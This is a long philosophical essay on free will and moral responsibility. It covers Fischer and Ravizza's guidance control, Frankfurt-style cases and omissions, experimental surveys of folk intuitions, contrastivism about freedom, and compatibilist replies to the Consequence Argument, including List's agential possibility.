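On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people have guidance control of an act if it results from their own mechanism and the mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is a way in which actions come about, such as ordinary deliberation. To test whether it responds to reasons, we keep the laws of nature and the type of mechanism as they were, change the reasons the agent has, and ask what would follow. The test comes in three strengths:

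- Weak responsiveness: in at least one such scenario, the agent has a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.
- Strong responsiveness: if the agent had a sufficient reason to do otherwise, she would recognise it, choose accordingly and act on it.
- Moderate responsiveness: the agent acts on such a reason in at least one scenario, as in the weak version, and also recognises reasons in a minimally coherent pattern.

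The strong version is too strict a condition for responsibility, because weak-willed people would fail it. Someone who knows that he should stop drinking but orders another glass may well be responsible for ordering it. The weak version is too easy to meet. Suppose a shoplifter would put the goods back to avoid a £50 fine but sees no reason to avoid a £500 fine. He responds to one reason, but so oddly that we might doubt whether he understands what a reason is. Moderate responsiveness excludes the shoplifter but not the drinker.

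In the polling booth, Jones's vote comes from ordinary deliberation. To test that mechanism, we imagine him deliberating without interference after learning, say, that Gore has taken bribes. If he would then vote for Bush, and if he generally recognises such reasons, the mechanism is responsive to reasons in the way guidance control requires. To find out whether Jones has regulative control, we ask whether he can vote for Bush with the device in place. He can't, but this doesn't affect the first result, because guidance control depends on how the mechanism would respond to other reasons, not on what Jones himself can do in his actual situation.

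The mechanism must also be the agent's own, because somebody could implant a mechanism that responds to reasons. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, discusses Derk Pereboom's example of Plum. Just before Plum decides to commit a murder, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. His reasoning is still moderately responsive to reasons, but it is hard to hold him responsible. In their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza say that a mechanism becomes an agent's own when he takes responsibility for it. Roughly, this means he comes to see himself, on good evidence, as someone whose choices affect the world and whom others may fairly blame for what he does.

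### Have alternatives come back?

One might object that Fischer and Ravizza's theory still depends on alternatives. A mechanism responds to reasons only if it would produce a different act in some other scenario, so the theory is about more than what actually happened. Steward similarly argues that we cannot properly describe what actually happens when someone acts without saying something about possibility.

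The theory refers to other possibilities, but they need not be open to the agent. To imagine Jones voting for Bush, we imagine a situation in which he has different reasons and the device doesn't interfere. He cannot bring that situation about. Similarly, a glass packed so well that nothing can break it now is still fragile, because it would break if someone dropped it without the packing. Guidance control therefore remains unary with respect to specific ability. But it comes close to requiring a general ability to do otherwise, and a theorist satisfied with alternatives of that kind could accept most of Fischer and Ravizza's account.

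The objection is harder to answer in the case of people who recognise reasons but rarely act on them. Mele describes an agoraphobic man who has not left his house for years. He would not go next door even for his daughter's wedding, though he badly wants to be there, but he would run outside if the house caught fire. He recognises reasons well enough and would act on at least one of them, so he seems to have guidance control over staying at home, yet it would be harsh to blame him for missing the wedding.

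Fischer and Ravizza hold that a mechanism that reacts to one reason for doing otherwise can react to any. They could then say either that the agoraphobic can respond to the wedding too, or that the fire would trigger a different mechanism. The first reply is implausible, and it relies on the sort of "can" that the theory was supposed to avoid. Lehrer's example of the man and the red sweets raised the same problem for the conditional analysis of ability. So it may be better to say that fear of burning is a different mechanism, provided there is a principled way to tell mechanisms apart.

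In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer admits that he has no explicit criterion for what counts as the mechanism. We need one to decide whether Matthew deserves praise. If the mechanism is ordinary deliberation uninfluenced by overwhelming guilt, it responds to reasons, and he does. If it is the whole of his practical reasoning, including his tendency to guilt, it may be unable to produce anything but a rescue, in which case he has no guidance control. If we define it so narrowly that it includes the exact thoughts he had on the beach, it could not operate in any scenario where he had different reasons.

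Fischer says that we can rely on clear cases, and that if we are unsure about mechanisms exactly when we are unsure about responsibility, the vagueness does no harm. This is reasonable for Black's device, which anyone would distinguish from Jones's own thinking, but less convincing for guilt, phobias and addictions, which belong to the agent's own psychology. In those cases, we may first decide whether the person is responsible and then describe the mechanism to match.

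### The man who didn't swim out

Failures to act seem at first to favour the principle of alternative possibilities. John, the man on the beach who would have been too late to save the drowning child, seems responsible only for not trying. The same seems true if the child would have stayed afloat for longer but unseen sharks would have eaten John on the way. The principle also seems to apply to people who fail to do something bad. Suppose a thug decides not to rob an old man in a parked car, unaware that five armed gangsters are guarding the car and would have shot him first. The thug may deserve some credit for his decision, but hardly for the fact that the old man kept his wallet.

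Such cases once led Fischer and Ravizza to treat acts and omissions differently. They thought a person could be responsible for an act without being able to refrain from it, but could be responsible for failing to do something only if able to do it. Frankfurt objected in 1994 that John's inability wasn't what excused him. Suppose there are no sharks, but if John had begun to think about a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have driven the thought from his mind. He still could not have saved the child, but he does seem responsible for failing to. Randolph Clarke and Alison McIntyre published cases with the same structure. The table, based on the cases in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, compares cases of this kind with their more ordinary counterparts.

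| What happened | Was the agent able to do it? | Would the right movements have succeeded? | Responsible for the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John ignores the child; sharks would have eaten him | No | No | No |
| John ignores the child; an irresistible desire would have stopped him considering a rescue | No | Yes | Yes |
| A ranger doesn't light a backfire to stop a forest fire; his fuel has leaked away and his matches are wet | No | No | No |
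| A ranger doesn't light a backfire; a neurologist would have stopped him deciding to | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sam forgets to babysit; a scientist would have stopped him remembering | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent is unable to do the thing in every row, so inability can't explain why we excuse him in only some of them. On Fischer's later view, responsibility for an omission requires guidance control of it. The agent's failure to move must come from his own moderately reasons-responsive mechanism, and the outcome must be sensitive to how he moves. John's decision to walk on meets the first condition in both versions. He fails the second only in the version with sharks, where the child would have drowned even if he had dived in. On this view, responsibility for omissions requires the same kind of control as responsibility for acts, and neither requires an alternative.

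The second part of the test needs a qualification, because backups can also affect outcomes. If Anna poisons a glass while a second poisoner waits in case she loses her nerve, the victim would have died whatever she did. Fischer therefore leaves out any "triggering event" that did not occur but would have started a sequence leading to the same result. With the second poisoner's dose left out, the victim would have lived if Anna had done nothing, so Anna has guidance control over the death. The sharks' attack on John doesn't count as a triggering event because it would have prevented a rescue without causing the drowning.

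This distinction may not always work. Suppose that as soon as John dived in, the sharks would have ignored him and eaten the child. Their attack would then have started a new sequence leading to the child's death, so it seems that we should disregard it and hold John responsible for failing to save the child. But he could have done no more for the child than in the original story, and it is odd for his responsibility to depend on whom the sharks would have eaten. Fischer accepts that it is sometimes unclear what counts as a triggering event. The ordinary thought that John's efforts would have been useless gives a better result here, and it concerns what would have happened if he had tried.

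### Asking people about Frankfurt cases

Philosophers often say that Jones is obviously responsible, and psychologists and experimental philosophers have tested whether other people agree. In *Frankfurt and the folk*, Miller and Feltz (2011) ran two studies in which participants tended to find agents responsible and blameworthy even though the agents lacked alternatives. One of the stories closely follows Mele and Robb's design. Mr Green wants a security guard, Mr Jones, to steal Mrs Green's car. He has a device implanted in Jones's brain that is set to make Jones decide to steal the car at exactly midnight, but at midnight Jones decides to steal it on his own. According to Cova, whether participants thought Jones could have done otherwise did not influence whether they held him responsible.

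Cova gave the same story to 200 people recruited online in the United States. He analysed only the 179 who said both that Jones could not have avoided stealing the car at midnight and that he could not have done anything else just then. Of these, 163 (91%) said that Jones was morally responsible. Cova also wanted to know whether people reach this verdict by comparing the story with one in which nobody has interfered with Jones's brain, as the second step of Frankfurt's argument might suggest. Fewer than half (46%) said they had made this comparison. Of those who had not, 89% held Jones responsible, compared with 94% of those who had, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants mostly explained their answers by saying that Jones had made a decision, had acted on his own, or had not been forced.

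Cova uses these results to defend a more direct argument. If people can see that Jones is responsible without the comparison, the argument doesn't need the claim that a backup makes no difference, so Levy's doubts about that claim don't affect it. The direct argument still depends on Jones having no relevant alternative. Cova's participants agreed that Jones couldn't have avoided the theft, but nobody asked them whether he could have avoided deciding on his own to steal, which is the alternative McKenna and Otsuka have in mind.

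A much larger study has a different weakness. In *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,887 people in twenty countries and sixteen languages. Participants read a story about Martin, who is thinking about killing a friend. Scientists have put a chip in his brain and will make him change his mind if he decides against it. Martin decides to kill the friend and does so, and the scientists never interfere. The researchers excluded people who thought that the scientists had to interfere, which left 2,525 participants. Of these, 82% said that Martin acted freely, and the average blameworthiness rating was 5.90 on a scale from 1 to 7. Respondents in Asia gave lower ratings for freedom, control, blame and punishment than those elsewhere.

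But in this story the scientists wait for Martin to make his own decision. He could have decided to spare his friend, though they would then have reversed the decision. That is a robust alternative by most standards, so a defender of the principle can agree that Martin deserves blame for deciding to kill. The high ratings suggest that most people will blame someone for a killing that was going to happen anyway, but they don't show that people will blame someone who could not even have decided against it.

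Another group in the same study read about a murderer in a deterministic universe, who also could not have done otherwise. Only 47% of those analysed said he acted freely, and his average blame rating was 4.67. If the lack of an alternative were all that mattered, the two murderers should have received similar ratings. The researchers suggest that Martin seems to be the source of his act in a way the other man does not. But the stories also differ in length and in the killers' motives, and the researchers excluded nearly a third of those who read about the deterministic universe because they failed a comprehension check.

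Other research suggests that people do care about alternatives when they judge freedom. In *It's not what you did, it's what you could have done*, Bernhard, LeBaron and Phillips report four studies in which participants were more likely to say that an agent acted freely if they saw the possible alternatives as normal. The studies were not presented as tests of Frankfurt cases, but they suggest one explanation for the results of such tests. Leaving a car where it is or sparing a friend is very normal, so people may keep treating it as an alternative even after reading about a device that would prevent it.

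*Frankfurt-Style Cases and Moral Responsibility* (2021) discusses a more general doubt about whether intuitive judgements have ever served as evidence in philosophy. If they have not, surveys of them would have no bearing on the principle. Cova's direct argument clearly relies on such a judgement. Frankfurt's own argument relies on it less, because he also defends the verdict by arguing that Black plays no part in explaining what Jones does. A survey can show how many people share the verdict, but it cannot show whether a fact that explains nothing about an act could still matter to blame.

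## Is an agent free only to do one thing rather than another?

The compulsive thief who could not leave the watch alone may still have had a choice about how and when to take it, so it may be a mistake to ask just whether he was free to take it. Contrastivists about freedom hold that nobody is ever simply free to do something, because freedom is a relation between an agent, an act and a contrast set. Someone may do a thing freely relative to one set but not another. This view goes further than the contrastive accounts of ability, action and responsibility discussed so far, which require an alternative but still give a single answer about each act.

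### Smoking outside, inside or not at all

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the main defenders of contrastivism, gives the example of Al, an alcoholic who drinks some whisky at eight o'clock on a Tuesday. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism*, Al may be free to drink whisky rather than wine, and at eight rather than at nine, but not free to drink whisky rather than something non-alcoholic, or to drink on Tuesday rather than wait until Wednesday.

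A smoker can be in the same position. Suppose Nina is so addicted that she cannot get through an evening without a cigarette. At a friend's flat, she can smoke on the balcony or in the kitchen, at nine o'clock or ten minutes later. She smokes on the balcony at nine.

| Contrast | Is Nina free to do the first rather than the second? |
|---|---|
| Smoking on the balcony or in the kitchen | Yes |
| Smoking at nine or at ten past | Yes |
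| Smoking this evening or abstaining | No |

The last row may sound odd, since Nina can smoke, but she lacks control over the contrast because only one side of it is open to her. All three verdicts follow from one rule. An agent is free to do A out of a contrast set if and only if the set has at least two members and every act in it, including A, is open to her.

"Was Nina free to smoke?" therefore has no answer until we know what we are comparing smoking with. Her host, who hates the smell of smoke, may be asking whether she was free to smoke on the balcony rather than in the kitchen, and she was. The answer is no if the question is whether she was free to smoke rather than abstain, which is probably what her doctor is asking. The host and the doctor can therefore give different answers even if they agree on every fact about Nina.

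Contrastivism differs from simply requiring an alternative. Someone who thinks that any alternative will do would say that Nina smoked freely, because she could have smoked in the kitchen. Someone who thinks that she must have been able to abstain would say that she did not. Each would change that verdict only if Nina's options changed, whereas a contrastivist's verdict depends on the comparison even when her options stay the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws this distinction for obligations. If cycling to work is best, taking the bus second best and driving worst, you ought to take the bus rather than drive, even though you could cycle.

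This is useful when we blame people. If a baby had been asleep in the kitchen and Nina had smoked there, she would have deserved blame for smoking there rather than on the balcony, but perhaps not for smoking rather than abstaining. Other theorists can get a similar result by treating "smoking" and "smoking in the kitchen" as different acts, only one of which she could have avoided. But the contrastivist can say which part of what she did was up to her without first deciding how many acts she performed.

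A drawback is that many of these freedoms are trivial. Baumann (2013), in *Contrastivism in Philosophy*, points out that a prisoner is free to bang his head against the left wall of his cell rather than the right, but not free to leave. He asks whether contrastivism can explain why some freedoms are worth so much more than others. Contrastivism can't explain this without a further account of which contrasts matter and for what purpose.

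### Free from what?

Contrasts also matter when we ask what an agent is free from. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Contrastivism #2 (Free Will)*, a video for a general audience, starts with a restaurant. A table is free if nobody has reserved it, and a bread roll is free if it costs nothing. In each case, "free" means that no relevant barrier is in the way, but the relevant barriers differ. He distinguishes two kinds of freedom for actions:

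- Freedom from causation: no cause prevents the agent from doing the act, and no cause prevents her from not doing it.
- Freedom from constraint: no coercion, compulsion, ignorance or other constraint on doing what she wants prevents her from doing the act.

Only freedom from causation is incompatible with determinism. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that both concepts are legitimate, but that philosophers need freedom from causation when they ask how human beings fit into the universe and the other concept when they ask who deserves blame. If blame required freedom from causation, he argues, we could never tell who deserved blame. An incompatibilist can reply that perhaps we can't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a more neutral position to him, on which no single kind of constraint is the relevant one. On that reading, he would take no side on whether anyone is ever responsible.

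The first definition mentions not doing the act but the second does not, so freedom from constraint looks unary. Taken literally, the second definition implies that Nina is free from constraint when she smokes, because her addiction prevents her from abstaining, not from smoking. Since Sinnott-Armstrong counts compulsion as an excuse, he needs a contrast here too, and can say that Nina is not free from constraint to smoke rather than abstain.

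Baumann wonders whether the different barriers show that "free" is ambiguous rather than contrastive. But an ambiguous word such as "bank" has unrelated meanings, whereas a single formula covers free tables, rolls and actions. A more serious problem is that the formula supports only part of the view, since a table can be free of reservations without any contrast with other tables. The restaurant examples suggest that freedom is relative to barriers, but only examples like that of Al and Nina suggest that it is also relative to alternative acts.

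### Who chooses the contrast?

People seldom say "rather than" when they ask whether someone acted freely. A contrastivist must either explain what determines the contrast set, the relevant alternatives, when none are stated, or accept that the question has no answer as it stands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several things that might determine the set, including the speaker's intentions, the question under discussion, and the situation of the agent or of the person assessing the claim.

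Suppose Nina sues a cigarette company, and its lawyer says she smoked freely, meaning that she could have bought another brand. If the speaker's intentions fixed the contrast, the lawyer would be right. Claims about obligation raise the same problem. It may be true that you ought to burn down your neighbour's house while she is at work rather than while she is inside, but it would be wrong to conclude that you ought to burn it down. The usual reply is that better options, such as leaving the house alone, are also relevant in any ordinary conversation, so it is false that you ought to burn the house down. Similarly, jurors who ask whether Nina smoked freely presumably want to know whether she could have abstained, whatever the lawyer meant.

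This reply relies on the question under discussion, a notion linguists already use for other purposes, such as explaining how stressing a word changes what a sentence conveys. But the lawyer and the jurors disagree about what the question is. Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, raises a similar difficulty for Alastair Norcross, whose accounts of moral terms compare an act with "the appropriate alternative", which varies with the context. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that both the context and the appropriate alternative are hard to specify, and he prefers a contrastivism on which no alternative counts as appropriate or inappropriate. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, clarifies the role he gives to linguistic context and suggests that his position is quite close to Sinnott-Armstrong's.

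Sinnott-Armstrong advises suspending judgement about claims that leave out the contrast. This avoids choosing a contrast arbitrarily, but a court cannot suspend judgement about whether to hold someone responsible. He could tell jurors to state the contrast and then decide, but they would still need to know which contrast matters for blame.

Someone might object that the question is whether Nina was really free, not whether she was free relative to some contrast set. A contrastivist can reply by choosing a special set. One such set contains only smoking and not smoking. On the simple rule above, Nina is then not free to smoke, and the account becomes the familiar requirement that the agent could have refrained. Another contains every option open to the agent. All its members are open to Nina by definition, so she is free, and the account becomes the weaker requirement that the agent had some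 alternative. Choosing a special set therefore leads back to the views contrastivism was supposed to improve on.

A neighbouring view, contextualism, holds that the truth of "she acted freely" depends on the context in which someone says it. *Non Relativist Contextualism about Free Will* (2010) reports an objection by Richard Feldman to John Hawthorne's version. Competent speakers easily see that "it's raining" and "the sun is shining" can both be true when said in different places. But if someone in a philosophy class denies that an act was free and someone in an ordinary conversation says that it was, most people would think that they disagree. Contrastivists can reply that the speakers no longer seem to disagree once they state their contrasts. For example, Nina's freedom to smoke outside rather than inside does not seem to conflict with her inability to abstain. Contrastivists still have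 to explain why speakers overlook the contrast when nobody states it.

### Reasoning from one contrast to another

Freedom cannot vary without limit from one contrast set to another, because Nina's being free relative to one set sometimes clearly implies that she is free relative to another. If she is free to choose among the balcony, the kitchen and the stairwell, she is free to choose between the balcony and the kitchen. If she is free to choose between the balcony and the kitchen, and between the kitchen and the stairwell, she is free to choose between the balcony and the stairwell. But her being free to smoke on the balcony rather than in the kitchen clearly does not imply that she is free to smoke rather than abstain.

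According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrastivists who have addressed the problem appeal to something that is not contrastive. For obligations, it is a single ranking of the options. What you ought to do depends on which options we compare, but their order stays the same. The natural counterpart for freedom is a list of the acts open to the agent. Together with the simple rule, the list supports both good inferences about Nina and blocks the bad one. It works only if we consider the same barrier throughout, since causation may rule out an act that compulsion does not.

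In this solution, each item on the list is a bare claim, such as "Nina can smoke on the balcony" or "Nina can smoke in the kitchen". If these claims explain the contrastive ones, contrastive freedom rests on unary abilities. A contrastivist could instead treat the contrasts as basic, but would then need another explanation of why the good inferences are good.

### If nothing explains the choice, is it luck?

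Explanations can also depend on contrasts. Warm weather may explain why it is raining rather than snowing, but not why it is raining rather than dry. Sinnott-Armstrong's *A contrastivist manifesto* (2008) extends the point to all reasons, including reasons for acting and reasons why things happen. So someone's reason for doing something may not explain why he did that rather than something else.

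This is awkward for libertarians, who hold that people have free will and that free will is incompatible with determinism. Suppose Nina's friend Paul, who is not addicted to anything, is torn between joining her on the balcony and staying indoors to finish a conversation. Nothing determines which he will do, and he goes out. His wish for her company explains why he went. But he would have had the same wishes and thoughts beforehand if he had stayed, so nothing about him seems to explain why he went rather than stayed. Critics conclude that it was a matter of luck.

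Robert Kane, one of the first to raise the dilemma about Black's prior sign, accepts that such choices have no contrastive explanation but denies that responsibility requires one. He thinks people exercise free will most clearly when they have good reasons for each option, because their choice is then rational whichever option they take. Paul, for example, had a reason for going, and he would also have had a reason if he had stayed.

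Neil Levy, who raised the case of Jillian and the drowning child, thinks this leaves libertarians with a dilemma. If they accept the demand for a contrastive explanation, they have difficulty meeting it, because Paul's reasons are the same whether he goes or stays. If they reject it, whatever makes Paul responsible for going seems to make him equally responsible for staying, even though he went. Kane could answer that people are responsible only for what they do. That seems right, but Kane would still have to explain what Paul contributed that made him go, when everything else about him would have fitted staying just as well. If Kane says only that Paul chose to go, the critics will say that this choice is what they wanted explained.

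Perhaps an explanation need not guarantee the result. If Paul had wanted company much more than he wanted to finish the conversation, his wish for company would have made going far more likely than staying, and we might accept that as explaining why he went rather than stayed. This doesn't help when the reasons are evenly balanced, or when someone acts on the weaker reason.

Whether Paul's choice was lucky may depend on what it is compared with. Julia Driver holds that luck is itself contrastive. A patient may be lucky to survive an illness rather than die of it, but not lucky to survive it rather than never catch it. Similarly, it may be luck that Paul went out rather than stayed, but it was not luck that he did one of those two things rather than throw his glass at the wall. This limits the luck, but it leaves luck in the contrast that worries the critics, between going out and staying.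 Baumann objects to Driver that making luck relative to a contrast does not explain how people can be responsible for what is a matter of luck, and the same is true here.

Explaining a contrast is also different from controlling it. Nina's addiction explains why she smoked rather than abstained, but she had no control over whether she smoked. When she takes a cigarette from a full packet, she could have taken the one next to it, yet there may be no explanation of why she didn't. So the lack of a contrastive explanation does not show that Paul lacked control. A critic can fairly reply that nobody deserves praise or blame for picking one of two identical cigarettes. The real worry is whether anything Paul did made the difference between going and staying. Two-way theorists face the same problem when they try to distinguish a choice from a chance event.

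### The captain, his wife and her cargo

If contrastivism describes how people ordinarily think, their judgements of freedom should change with the alternatives they have in mind. Phillips and Knobe (2009), in *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom*, tested a related idea on visitors to a shopping mall in North Carolina. They adapted a story from Aristotle in which a captain can keep his ship from capsizing in a storm only by throwing something heavy overboard. Some participants read that he threw out his wife's expensive cargo, and others read that he threw out his wife. Those who read about the cargo were much more willing to say that he was forced to do it.

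In a second story, the chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug. In one version the drug cures a patient the doctor dislikes, and in the other it kills a patient the doctor likes. In both versions the doctor knows what the drug will do and prescribes it. Participants were more inclined to say that the doctor was forced to prescribe the drug, and did not really have the option of refusing, when it cured the patient. Phillips and Knobe suggest that people's moral judgements affect whether they see another option as open, which in turn affects whether they think the agent was forced.

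Phillips, Luguri and Knobe, in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, repeated the captain study online and also asked how relevant it was to consider that he could have decided not to throw the cargo, or his wife, overboard. Participants rated this as much more relevant for the wife (5.72 on a seven-point scale) than for the cargo (3.43). The results fitted the idea that relevance affects judgements of force, but they also fitted the idea that judgements of force affect relevance. So the researchers ran an experiment using only the cargo story. One group summarised the story, and the other wrote about what else the captain could have decided to do. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

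| Study | Participants | Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and Knobe, captain | 52 | He was forced | Cargo 4.6, wife 1.9 |
| Phillips and Knobe, doctor | 56 | The doctor was forced | Cure 4.9, death 2.9 |
| Phillips and Knobe, doctor | 60 | The doctor did not really have the option of not prescribing | Cure 5.5, death 2.9 |
| Phillips and colleagues, captain | 400 | He was forced | Cargo 5.56, wife 2.54 |
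| Phillips and colleagues, cargo only | 106 | He was forced | Summary 6.17, alternatives 5.46 |

The last study is the best evidence that thinking about alternatives affects judgements of freedom, because both groups read the same story. The effect was fairly small, about 0.7 of a point compared with 3 points between the cargo and wife cases, and both groups still mostly agreed that the captain was forced. The result also doesn't clearly favour contrastivism. Participants wrote, for example, that the captain could have thrown his own things overboard. People who thought of this may have concluded that he had an option they had missed, which would make him freer on any account that requires an alternative. Contrastivism predicts more specifically that judgements will change with the comparison even when people agree about the options.

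Phillips and colleagues came closer to testing that in a study of causation with 250 participants. After reading about a student who failed a chemistry class, some participants imagined that the professor had taught better, and others imagined that he had unfairly raised the student's marks. Those who imagined better teaching agreed more that the professor had partly caused the failure (2.36 against 1.50), even though those who imagined raised marks more often wrote that the student would have passed. Participants' judgments about causation therefore depended on which alternative they considered, and not just on whether it would have changed the outcome. But the researchers didn't ask whether the professor had acted freely.

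The word "forced" is another complication, because saying that someone was forced to do something often excuses him. People may say that the captain was forced to sacrifice his cargo, which was the right thing to do, but refuse to say that he was forced to sacrifice his wife, because that would sound like a defence of killing her. "Did not really have the option" can be used in a similar way. The participants may therefore have agreed about what the captain and the doctor were able to do, and disagreed only about what would have been acceptable.

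## Does an agent have alternatives if its behaviour is determined?

The captain who threw his wife overboard could apparently have kept her on board. If determinism is true, however, the laws of nature and the state of the world a million years earlier together entailed that he would throw her overboard. Many philosophers conclude that nobody in a deterministic world can do anything except what they do. This conclusion threatens contrastive accounts but not unary ones. Compatibilists who want to keep alternatives therefore look for a sense of "can" in which people can do otherwise even if determinism is true.

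### The Consequence Argument

The best-known argument that determinism removes alternatives is van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. Suppose that Clara has tea at noon. Applied to her, the version in Cyr and Gilley's *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) has the following steps:

1. If determinism is true, a complete description of the world before there were any people, together with the laws of nature, entails that Clara has tea at noon.
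2. Nobody has a choice about this entailment.
3. Nobody has a choice about the distant past.
4. So nobody has a choice about whether Clara has tea if those laws hold.
5. Nobody has a choice about the laws.
6. So nobody has a choice about whether Clara has tea.

Steps 4 and 6 rely on a rule called Beta: if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about whether q is true if p is, then nobody has a choice about q. Thomas McKay and David Johnson published a counterexample in 1996. Suppose someone could have tossed a coin, but nobody did. Nobody has a choice about its not landing heads, because nobody could have made it land heads, and the same is true of tails. Beta then implies that nobody has a choice about its landing neither way, but the person who could have tossed it did have that choice. Michael Huemer repaired the argument in 2000 by taking "nobody has a choice about p" to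 mean that p would still be true whatever anyone did. The coin is no longer a counterexample, since it might have landed heads if someone had tossed it. In *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended*, Schlosser admits that he has no counterexample to Huemer's version that doesn't presuppose compatibilism, and aims for a stalemate.

Other compatibilists reject step 3 or step 5. They say that Clara could have had coffee, but they disagree about what would then have been different. Multiple-pasts compatibilists say the past, and local-miracle compatibilists say the laws, though only slightly. Neither group claims that she can change the past or break a law. But Cyr and Gilley point out that both views give up something intuitive, since most of us think that what has already happened limits what we can do now.

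A unary theorist can accept the whole argument, because it concludes only that Clara had no choice about whether she had tea. It doesn't show that she lacked the ability to have it or that she had it for someone else's reasons. Fischer's guidance control, for example, depends on how she came to have the tea. Determinism may still threaten a unary account through a separate argument that doesn't depend on alternatives. Some incompatibilists hold that people are free only if they are the ultimate source of their actions, and that nobody can be if causes from before their birth determined what they do.

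### "She would have, if she had chosen to"

The traditional way to reconcile alternatives with determinism is the conditional analysis. On this analysis, Clara could have had coffee because she would have had it if she had chosen to. Determinism doesn't make this conditional false, because a different choice could have had a different effect under the same laws.

Lehrer's man with the bowl of red sweets is one counterexample, and Schlosser discusses two more. Alan is so terrified of spiders that he cannot choose to lift one, although he is strong and dexterous enough to do so if he chose to. Betty is in a coma, but she would eat her breakfast if she chose to, because she could only make that choice if she were awake. The analysis therefore wrongly implies that Alan is able to lift a spider and that Betty is able to eat her breakfast.

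List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, adds a logical objection adapted from Lehrer. Suppose that Alan isn't trying to lift a spider, and that if he isn't trying, he can't lift one. It follows that he can't lift one. But it doesn't follow that he would fail if he tried, so "he can" and "he would if he tried" do not mean the same thing. An agent can also be able to do something even when it is false that she would succeed if she tried. In J. L. Austin's example, a skilled golfer tries to make an easy putt and misses, although she could have made it.

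Schlosser responds to the golfer by giving up the claim that the conditional has to be true of everyone who has the ability. He responds to Alan and Betty by adding further conditions. On his account, it is enough for S to be able to do A that:

- both doing A and intending to do A are in S's repertoire;
- if S intended to do A, S would do it because of that intention;
- across some pattern of nearby possible worlds, S has a reason to do A, intends to do it for that reason and behaves with at least minimal rational coherence.

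Alan and Betty don't meet the first condition, since neither can form the intention. Clara meets all three if she knows how to order coffee, would get it if she intended to, and would intend to if, say, the tea had run out. Critics of the conditional analysis often ask whether the agent could have made the different choice, then whether she could have chosen to make it, and so on. Schlosser stops this regress at the agent's reasons, arguing that we want people to respond to reasons and that it would make no sense to require that they also control which reasons they have.

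This explains, without mentioning determinism, why Alan lacks an alternative, and it doesn't imply that everybody in a deterministic world lacks one. But an incompatibilist can accept that Clara meets all three conditions and still ask whether she could have had coffee given the reasons she actually had. Schlosser takes the third condition largely from Fischer and Ravizza, so he would test Clara in much the same way as they would, but he disagrees with them about whether passing the test means that she could have done otherwise.

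### The pianist at the audition

More recently, Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin have treated the ability to do otherwise as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. On this view, Clara keeps her ability to order coffee while she orders tea, even in a deterministic world.

Incompatibilists don't deny that a determined agent can have the general ability to do otherwise, but they say this isn't enough for free will. List gives the example of a pianist who can normally play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes under the pressure of an audition. The pianist still has the general ability, but it would be harsh to say that they could have played better that afternoon.

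A fully specific ability would be what someone can do given every fact about the moment, including the position of every particle. If determinism is true and we also hold the laws fixed, nobody has a fully specific ability to do anything other than what they actually do. General ability, by contrast, gives people alternatives too easily. But there are many kinds of ability between these two. For example, we could hold fixed the audition, the piano and the pianist's state of mind, but not the exact position of every particle in the pianist's brain.

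### Four physical states and two states of mind

List takes this kind of approach. He rejects the conditional and dispositional accounts, and says someone can do otherwise only if doing otherwise is unconditionally possible. But he thinks the relevant kind of possibility is defined by our best theory of human agency, such as psychology or decision theory, and not by physics. Such a theory describes what he calls agential states, which include a person's beliefs, aims and visible surroundings but not the state of the underlying particles.

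List assumes supervenience, which means that the physical state of the world fixes the agential state, so there is no difference in Clara's mind without some physical difference. He also assumes multiple realisability, which means that several physical states can give rise to the same agential state. In the example below, the world is in one of four physical states just before noon, and each state has only one possible future. In the first two, Clara's earlier life was the same at the agential level.

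| Physical state | Clara's agential state | What she does at noon |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | Undecided between tea and coffee | Has tea |
| p2 | Undecided between tea and coffee | Has coffee |
| p3 | Has decided to have nothing | Has nothing |
| p4 | Has decided to have nothing | Has nothing |

On List's definition, something is possible for Clara at a given time if it happens in at least one agential history that matches her actual one up to then. Physical possibility is defined the same way, but with physical histories. If the world is in p1, tea is the only physically possible outcome. But Clara's being undecided is compatible with both p1 and p2, so both tea and coffee are possible for her. If she has already decided to have nothing, only one future is possible at either level. The agential histories form a branching tree like the ones in stit logic, even though no physical history branches.

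List uses the agential level mainly because physics does little to explain what people do. The sciences that do explain it describe people as choosing among several options, and he thinks we should believe in whatever our best theories cannot do without. His view would therefore be refuted if psychologists found that people's agential states always left only one possible action, and he would have to accept that people could not do otherwise.

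### Which past do we hold fixed?

Critics have argued that the second future in List's model isn't available. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) argued that under List's own assumptions, physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the agential level. Sekatskaya and Gebharter, in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, call this the collapse argument and restate it in List's terms. Suppose the actual state is p1. The laws then lead to a physical state in which Clara has tea, and by supervenience that state fixes the agential state too. She could have coffee only if the world were in p2 instead. Sekatskaya and Gebharter find it absurd to call an agential future open to her when every physical future that would produce it is closed.

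Cyr and Gilley compare Clara's situation to a video game that seems able to continue in two ways from the point a player has reached. Either of two strings of code could produce what is on the screen, and each leads to only one continuation. If the player learned which string was running, they would rightly think that only one continuation was ever possible. Cyr and Gilley conclude that List's alternatives reflect only a limit on what psychology can predict. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses another example, the "atomic slit case", to show that physical facts can bear on what is possible for an agent.

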